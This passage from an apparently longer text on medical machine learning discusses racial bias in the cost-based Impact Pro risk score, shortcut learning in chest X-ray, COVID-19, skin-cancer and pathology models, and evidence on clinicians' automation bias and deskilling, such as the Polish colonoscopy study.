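Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict hospital billing, an imperfect record of who had sepsis. A similar mismatch affected far more people through software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Health systems used that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the scores understated Black patients' needs.

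The product was Impact Pro, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells it to hospitals. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

### Comparing patients with the same score

The scores helped select patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their doctor received a summary of the case and decided whether the programme might help.

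The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. It predicted total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the model's inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product.

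A comparison of average scores would have revealed little, because the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2.

The team therefore compared patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, these patients should have been about equally ill whatever their race. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

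Blood tests and blood pressure readings supported this result. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Judging by earlier research, a difference of that size implies a 30% difference in mortality.

### Right about cost, wrong about need

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A check of the model's calibration by race against cost, its own target, would have found almost nothing wrong.

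The bias arose because care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care may keep poorer patients from getting care, and that distrust or doctors' biases may also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

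The software could pick up such differences without knowing anyone's race. Suppose a model predicts next year's cost as $2,000, plus $2,000 for each chronic condition, plus 40% of last year's spending. Two hypothetical patients have the same four conditions, equally severe, but the second has trouble getting to appointments.

| | Patient A (white) | Patient B (Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | $10,000 | $5,500 |
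| Starting amount | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Four chronic conditions | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 40% of last year's spending | $4,000 | $2,200 |
| Predicted cost | $14,000 | $12,200 |

If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $13,000, Patient A gets a nurse and Patient B does not. Both predictions may be exactly right, because Patient B will probably have the same trouble getting care next year. Patient B would need a fifth condition to qualify, which would raise the predicted cost to $14,200.

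### What a reader of the formula would see

The invented formula is about as intelligible as a model can be, and nothing in it looks wrong. More illness and higher past spending both raise the predicted cost. An additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia would have the same bias if its developers trained it on cost. Its curves could look just as sensible, so doctors would have to question the use of cost as the target to find the bias.

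Post hoc explanations have the same limitation. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation of this software would probably show that cost mattered a great deal, but would not reveal the unequal access to care behind the costs.

A readable model can sometimes lead a doctor to suspect that it is measuring use of health care rather than illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. All three are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, but none has much to do with stroke.

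Readability also helps once the problem is known. In the invented formula, the two patients differ only in last year's spending, so they would get the same score if the developers removed that term and retrained the model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this approach by training simple and complex models on future cost, then checking how well they identified people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It concludes that when developers have only a stand-in for the outcome they care about, leaving out some inputs can make a model both fairer and more accurate about that outcome. This is only a partial remedy because the remaining terms still reflect spending, so an illness that doctors tend to undertreat will still add too little to the score.

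People can find this problem only if they know what the software predicts. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) give a typical example in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations. A manager describes the software as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, and only the developer's promotional material states that it predicts cost.

An auditor then plots a direct measure of health against the score, separately for each racial group. This requires the scores, the patients' race and their medical records, but not the formula.

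Predicting cost more accurately does not solve the problem of using cost to stand for illness, as recent work on Medicare payments shows. Medicare pays private insurers according to each member's expected cost, using a public formula that adds up weights for 115 categories of illness. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement called Franklin, which uses the same data but combines many decision trees. Franklin explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for the current formula.

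| Share of each group in the lowest tenth of costs | Current formula | Franklin | Actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Franklin's predictions match actual spending almost exactly, so they reproduce any shortfall in the care that Black and Hispanic people receive. The table does not adjust for health, so differences in illness could explain part of the gap. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that minority groups are known to have lower spending at similar levels of clinical risk. They developed Franklin to set payments, and a health system that used it to choose patients for extra care could rank more Black and Hispanic people at the bottom.

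### Training on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. "Avoidable" costs were those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
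| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected. The new group accounted for less of total spending than the original group, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending that a care programme might prevent.

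The study is better known for a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of automatically identified patients who were Black. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a real prediction is made. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

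Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers called this a first step and hoped to include improvements in a later version of the product.

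UnitedHealth said publicly that the research had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to stop using the product unless it could show that it did not discriminate. UnitedHealth's description of the cost model was accurate, but it did not show that predicted cost was a fair way to allocate places in a care programme.

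### Objections to the study and the remedy

Counts of chronic conditions have some of the same bias as costs. Doctors can diagnose only patients who come in, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge in the playbook. They add that blood pressure readings are missing for people who stay away, and recommend checking a score against several measures of health. If Black patients are more likely to go undiagnosed, the study probably understated how much sicker they were at a given score. A model trained on diagnoses would then also underestimate their needs, though by less than one trained on cost.

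The sickest patients may also not gain the most from a care programme, as the Kaiser studies of follow-up calls suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues recognise that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question. Their experiments show only that a different target would match places more closely to illness, not that it would make more people healthier.

A health system may also choose cost as the target because it wants the programme to save money, and the 2019 paper accepts that this choice was reasonable. But the paper argues that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost for a hospital that wants to save money. In the experiment, targeting avoidable cost also selected more Black patients.

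Some researchers would keep cost as the target and correct the payments to insurers instead. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) tested this on 4.4 million Medicare beneficiaries in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*. They adjusted the payment formula to reach spending targets they considered fair for minority groups, without worsening its overall fit. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that Medicare's records of race contain errors and that broad corrections could introduce new biases. Higher payments also don't determine which patients get a nurse.

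### Checking other scores against health

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models trained to predict high spending in a national survey, so the problem is not confined to one company's product. The playbook lists other doubtful targets from its researchers' work with health organisations. Models that predict missed appointments, for example, may treat a patient who had no transport like one who chose not to come. Readmission is a doubtful measure of illness for a similar reason.

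The playbook also describes an audit of the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every American emergency department uses to decide who to see first. The index relies partly on a guess at how many resources a patient will use. At one large hospital, doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the researchers looked for those conditions in the records. The index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

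Such audits may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method that compares possible targets to find the one likely to produce the least bias. In a test on the cost example, it needed only 1,024 patients, or 3% of those available.

Replacing cost with a medical outcome does not guarantee equal treatment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses its Care Assessment Need (CAN) score, which predicts hospitalization or death, to help choose veterans for extra care. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* reports on an audit of 4.3 million veterans, in which the score missed a larger share of high-risk Black veterans than of high-risk white veterans. Several statistical corrections failed to close the gap.

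A higher miss rate does not by itself prove that a score is biased. Suppose a model estimates the risk of death correctly and flags only people whose risk is 40%. In a group of 1,000 people, half at 40% and half at 10%, it will miss 50 of the 250 expected deaths, or 20%. In a younger group with 100 people at 40% and 900 at 10%, the same model will miss 90 of 130, or 69%.

Black veterans in the audit were younger than white veterans, and their scores matched those of white veterans of similar age and health. These equal scores may still be wrong, because the model may underestimate Black veterans' risk at a given age. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that age has the most influence in the CAN model that predicts death within a year, and that Black veterans tend to die younger. A more direct test would be to compare death rates among Black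 and white veterans with the same score, as the 2019 study did with illness.

That test can also show a gap in the other direction. The Incidental Economist's *VHA’s Risk Prediction Model* describes a study of another VA score, STORM, which estimates risks for patients who take opioids. Black veterans were less likely than white veterans with similar scores to have a serious adverse event on record. Some events may have gone unrecorded because patients did not seek care, but Black veterans also had lower odds of dying, and deaths are much less likely to go unrecorded.

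## Image models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

The risk models described so far use lists of named facts, so a reviewer can ask whether asthma or last year's spending belongs on the list. An image model uses a grid of pixels, and no one specifies which aspects of the picture it should use. It can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the disease in the training images for unrelated reasons. One example is the style of lettering that one hospital puts on its X-rays.

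### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They built the models for the experiment, using a published design. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

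The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
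|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the combined model did about as well as one trained there alone. The apparent gain in its pooled AUC, 0.931, comes from comparing patients across hospitals. At these rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs of sick and healthy patients used to calculate the pooled AUC consist of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

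A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and these helped the network but were not necessary. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and an average of 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

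Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Among patients with portable scans, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a model could improve its pneumonia predictions by identifying the department.

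To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The sets were sampled to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from, so this is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue.

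The evidence of harm at new hospitals is weaker. Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals. The AUCs for Indiana are imprecise because it had only 39 images with pneumonia. The model trained on both hospitals' natural data also had the highest AUC in Indiana. Its internal test badly overstated its accuracy, but there is no sign that pooling the data made it worse elsewhere.

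### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then perfectly separated positive from negative images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) tested what such detectors learn.

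According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the groups had mostly published instructions instead of finished models, so the team built and audited hundreds of its own, which were also laboratory models. One dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Models trained on it lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

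The team expected better results from a second dataset, in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. Models trained on it also did well on its held-out images but poorly on the other dataset. Simpler networks did not close the gap, and neither did stricter labels that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A rise of 13.85 is enough to move an estimate from 0.1% to 99.9%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and at most four had a larger effect than the marker.

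The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the model's output. Positive images tended to show the shoulders at the very top of the frame, and moving them there in a negative image raised the log-odds by 6.57.

The networks relied partly on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positives and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, along with the markers and the image borders. The team concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from the disease itself.

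### A skin-cancer classifier on the market

The third case involves a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe, which Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas through a skin microscope, first without and then with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

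| | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

After someone drew on the skin beside the same moles, the model raised more than three times as many false alarms, because the ink pushed the scores of more benign moles above the threshold. The AUC fell only slightly, presumably because the ink also raised the scores of melanomas and left much of the ranking intact.

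Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the training photographs of melanomas, which would make sense because doctors mark the lesions they intend to cut out. The ink would be a sign of a doctor's suspicion, like the blood cultures in Epic's first sepsis model.

The experiment with skin markings tested a marketed product, but it does not show that any patient had an unnecessary operation. A doctor who has already marked a mole for removal may not be relying on a computer's opinion. Scale bars are more worrying because imaging equipment can add them to any photograph. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder, on photographs of 130 lesions with six manufacturers' scale bars superimposed. Without a bar, specificity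 was 87.9%. With four of the six bars, it was between 0% and 43.9%, so at worst the classifier flagged every benign mole.

### Why additive models do not carry over to pixels

In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, each curve had a meaning because its feature, such as age, meant the same thing in every record. A pixel has no fixed meaning. The one in row 100, column 60 may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, and it will show something else if the first patient stands slightly to the left.

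The X-rays in these studies were reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, so an additive model would need 50,176 curves, one for each pixel, and a radiologist couldn't judge any of them. Disease shows up in patterns across many pixels, and there are about 1.3 billion possible pairs of pixels.

One way around this is to have a network summarise the image and then apply a readable formula to the summary. DeGrave and colleagues did this by fitting a logistic regression to 1,024 features from a pretrained network. Anyone could read the regression's weights, but the features had no names, and the model generalised no better than the others.

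In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to make predictions from named features. For knee X-rays, one network scores signs that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a second stage predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can correct a score and see how the prediction changes. The typical error in the severity grade was about 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the extra stage did not reduce accuracy on this task. The design also gave some protection against shortcuts. In a test on bird photographs with backgrounds that changed after training, concept models got the species wrong about half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for an ordinary network.

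The approach needs experts to label every sign in the training images. Its first stage is also still a black box, so a score named "bone spurs" could depend partly on a marker in the corner of the image. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores can carry information about the outcome beyond the concepts they are named after. The label a doctor reads would then not fully describe what the score measures.

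### Three ways to look for a shortcut

As with the asthma pattern, testing on held-out cases rarely reveals a shortcut, because those cases often contain the same misleading clues as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Testing at a new hospital is a better check and requires no theory about what the shortcut might be. But a drop in accuracy there does not identify the cause, since the new hospital may have different patients or define the disease differently.

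A shortcut can also work at a new hospital, so testing a model there may not reveal it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and others on a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so the network could pass an external test and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either could serve as a shortcut there.

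Altering an image gives the most direct evidence that a network relies on a feature, because everything else in the image stays the same. The ink and marker experiments show that the feature itself changed the output. But somebody must first suspect the feature, and a clumsy edit may itself change the output, which is why the random patches were a useful control. Image-generating models can widen the search for such features. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays, and its experiments suggest that networks trained to diagnose several conditions at once may use shortcuts.

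Heat maps, which colour the regions that most influenced an output, can raise the suspicion that a model relies on something other than the disease. They highlighted the ink in the melanoma study and markers, arrows and image corners in the COVID-19 study. But a heat map shows only where the evidence is, so a highlighted area over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or the grain of a particular scanner. In the NIH images, the features that identified the hospital were spread over most of the X-ray, and Zech and colleagues call heat maps inexact. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also use clues that people cannot see.

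A developer can therefore do best by using a heat map to form a suspicion, editing images to test it, and trying the model on images from new hospitals to find failures nobody suspected. Checking the images before training also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can detect only one kind of difference, such as sharpness. These networks could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

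### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to a particular task. The model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined which images got similar lists from ten such models for microscope slides of tissue. The study used 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres.

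For each image, the researchers took the 50 most similar others and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Dividing the first total by the second gives an index that is above 1 if cancer type matters more than centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score they discuss is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's output identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. When a prediction of cancer type based on similar images was wrong, the closest misleading image came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

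Later work uses a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 34 centres. It considers only similar images that share either the centre or the type (of cancer or tissue), but not both. The score is the fraction that share the type, so a perfect score is 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and others found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports improving these scores by training models further on public slides of the same tissue, prepared with 13 staining methods and seven scanners. The models were trained to give the same spot similar numbers whatever the stain or scanner. Scores for seven models rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, with little change in how well the models distinguished tissue types. The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to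 stop training, so these scores somewhat overstate the improvement, but average results also improved on separate tests of predicting gene activity and classifying slides.

For chest X-rays, the recent evidence is less clear. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. But a program had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. Such errors could hide part of the gap.

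*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined three networks of a newer design on 200 chest X-rays. In each network, one component drew mainly on annotations near the image corners in 62% to 88% of the images. Showing that a diagnosis depends on those annotations would require erasing them and checking whether the output changes.

The same caution applies to the slide models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may contain information about the hospital without relying on it for a diagnosis. Removing that information can also do harm, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their scanners. A cancer centre that receives the most advanced cases will have slides that look different for medical reasons, and training a model to ignore every difference between centres could make it ignore signs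 of disease as well as differences in staining.

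## How computer advice affects clinicians' own skill

If a neural network has relied on the lettering in a corner of a chest X-ray, radiologists who examine the lungs themselves can overrule it. This safeguard depends on their skill and willingness to disagree with a computer. In 2017, Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini warned in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* that machine learning could weaken doctors' skills.

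Cabitza and colleagues feared that doctors who rely on a system would become less able to reach a diagnosis from signs and symptoms. Doctors might also neglect whatever the record leaves out, such as a patient's social situation, and the paper used the asthma rule as an example. Another danger was false certainty, because doctors often disagree about what a scan or a finding shows, but developers usually train a model on one label per case, as if that label were correct. Many accurate models are also black boxes, so their flaws may be hard to find. Cabitza and colleagues wanted hospitals to ask for proof that a system improves patients' outcomes compared with usual care, and not to rely on accuracy figures alone.

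Critics replied within months. In *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine?*, McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) accepted the concerns but argued that they apply to many kinds of analysis and result from poor study design and careless use. Raamana, in *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?*, objected to the evidence that Cabitza and colleagues cited. Their source on deskilling was based on interviews with 78 American primary care doctors about electronic records and clinical guidelines, not machine learning. Their source on disagreement among observers found that it badly affected one type of model but not another. Licitra, Trama and Hosni (2017), in *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support System*, were milder, and suggested treating unintended consequences as opportunities to improve the methods.

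Little of this is peculiar to machine learning, as the critics rightly say. The problem is no smaller for a hospital as a result, and it also applies to intelligible models, since a tired doctor can follow a ten-term score as blindly as a neural network. A more serious weakness is that the article presented two experiments as evidence of lost skill, although neither measured it.

### When the computer is wrong

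In an experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. When the trace came with a wrong computer reading, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. McDonald and colleagues pointed out that the residents were more accurate overall with the computer's help, which Cabitza and colleagues had not mentioned.

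The two results are compatible if the computer is usually right. Suppose a wrong computer reading lowers clinicians' accuracy by nine percentage points and a right one raises it by nine. If the computer is right nine times in ten, average accuracy rises by about seven points, but the patients whose traces it misreads are still worse off than without it.

Such errors do reach patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whom software had diagnosed with one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected most of the errors but missed 36, and 12 patients inappropriately received blood-thinning drugs. The study had no comparison group of doctors reading without the software, so some of the 36 might have been misdiagnosed anyway.

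The other experiment tested computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or breast X-ray. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers, 30 of them radiologists, each judged 180 mammograms both with and without the marks. Sixty of the mammograms came from women with cancer. The original study had found no significant effect of CAD on average.

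Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that opposite effects were cancelling out in the average. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They rated each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for someone who can't tell cancers from normal cases and 1 for a perfect reader. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They then used logistic regression to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to spot a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD.

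CAD raised the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the six most able readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Cabitza and colleagues reported only the loss, and both McDonald's team and Raamana complained about this. The gain was smaller in percentage points but applied to far more decisions. It amounts to about 32 more detections in 1,980 decisions, compared with about 13 more misses in 90 decisions for the loss.

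The loss among the best readers is also uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the data. People selected for unusually good results also tend to do a little worse the next time, even if nothing else changes. The team thinks this had little influence, because readers' overall ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity.

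The software's marks may explain the pattern, though. They covered most of the easier cancers but missed most of the harder ones, and a reader may take the absence of a mark as reassurance. In two further studies that deliberately included many cancers the software had missed, radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with CAD than without it.

The problem persists with newer software. An experiment by Thomas Dratsch and others in Germany and the Netherlands, reported in Inside Precision Medicine, found that AI suggestions could bias mammogram readers at every level of experience.

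### Automation bias and deskilling

These experiments all concern automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. It can occur the first time someone uses a system, without any loss of skill. The residents who accepted a wrong reading might still have read the same trace correctly without the computer's advice.

Deskilling takes longer, and to detect it researchers have to compare people's unaided work before and after a period of using the tool. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Lenharo describes a clear case in a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

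The two problems also need different remedies. A warning that the computer may be wrong could reduce automation bias, but it would not restore a skill someone has stopped practising.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

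Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

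| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

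Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, as if waiting for a box to appear. In another experiment, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

But the study was observational, and all four centres adopted the software, so there was no group of doctors without AI for comparison. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in the same period, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI. Busier doctors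 may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

The figure for examinations with AI on also fits this explanation. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the unaided rate would have dropped to 22.4% without any change in the doctors. The software would then have raised it to 25.3%, a relative gain of 13%, compared with about 20% in a randomized trial of the same device. The data can't distinguish this explanation from that of Budzyń and colleagues, who suspect that the doctors got worse at examinations without AI. They suspect that randomized trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group often use AI on their other patients.

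The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall, weighted by the number of examinations. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back towards the average.

Not every measure got worse. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods, so any growths they overlooked were probably less advanced.

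In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the effect. In a published reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Lenharo's news article is less careful, presenting the study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

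### Two studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. At least two other studies are relevant, and neither found a decline in skill.

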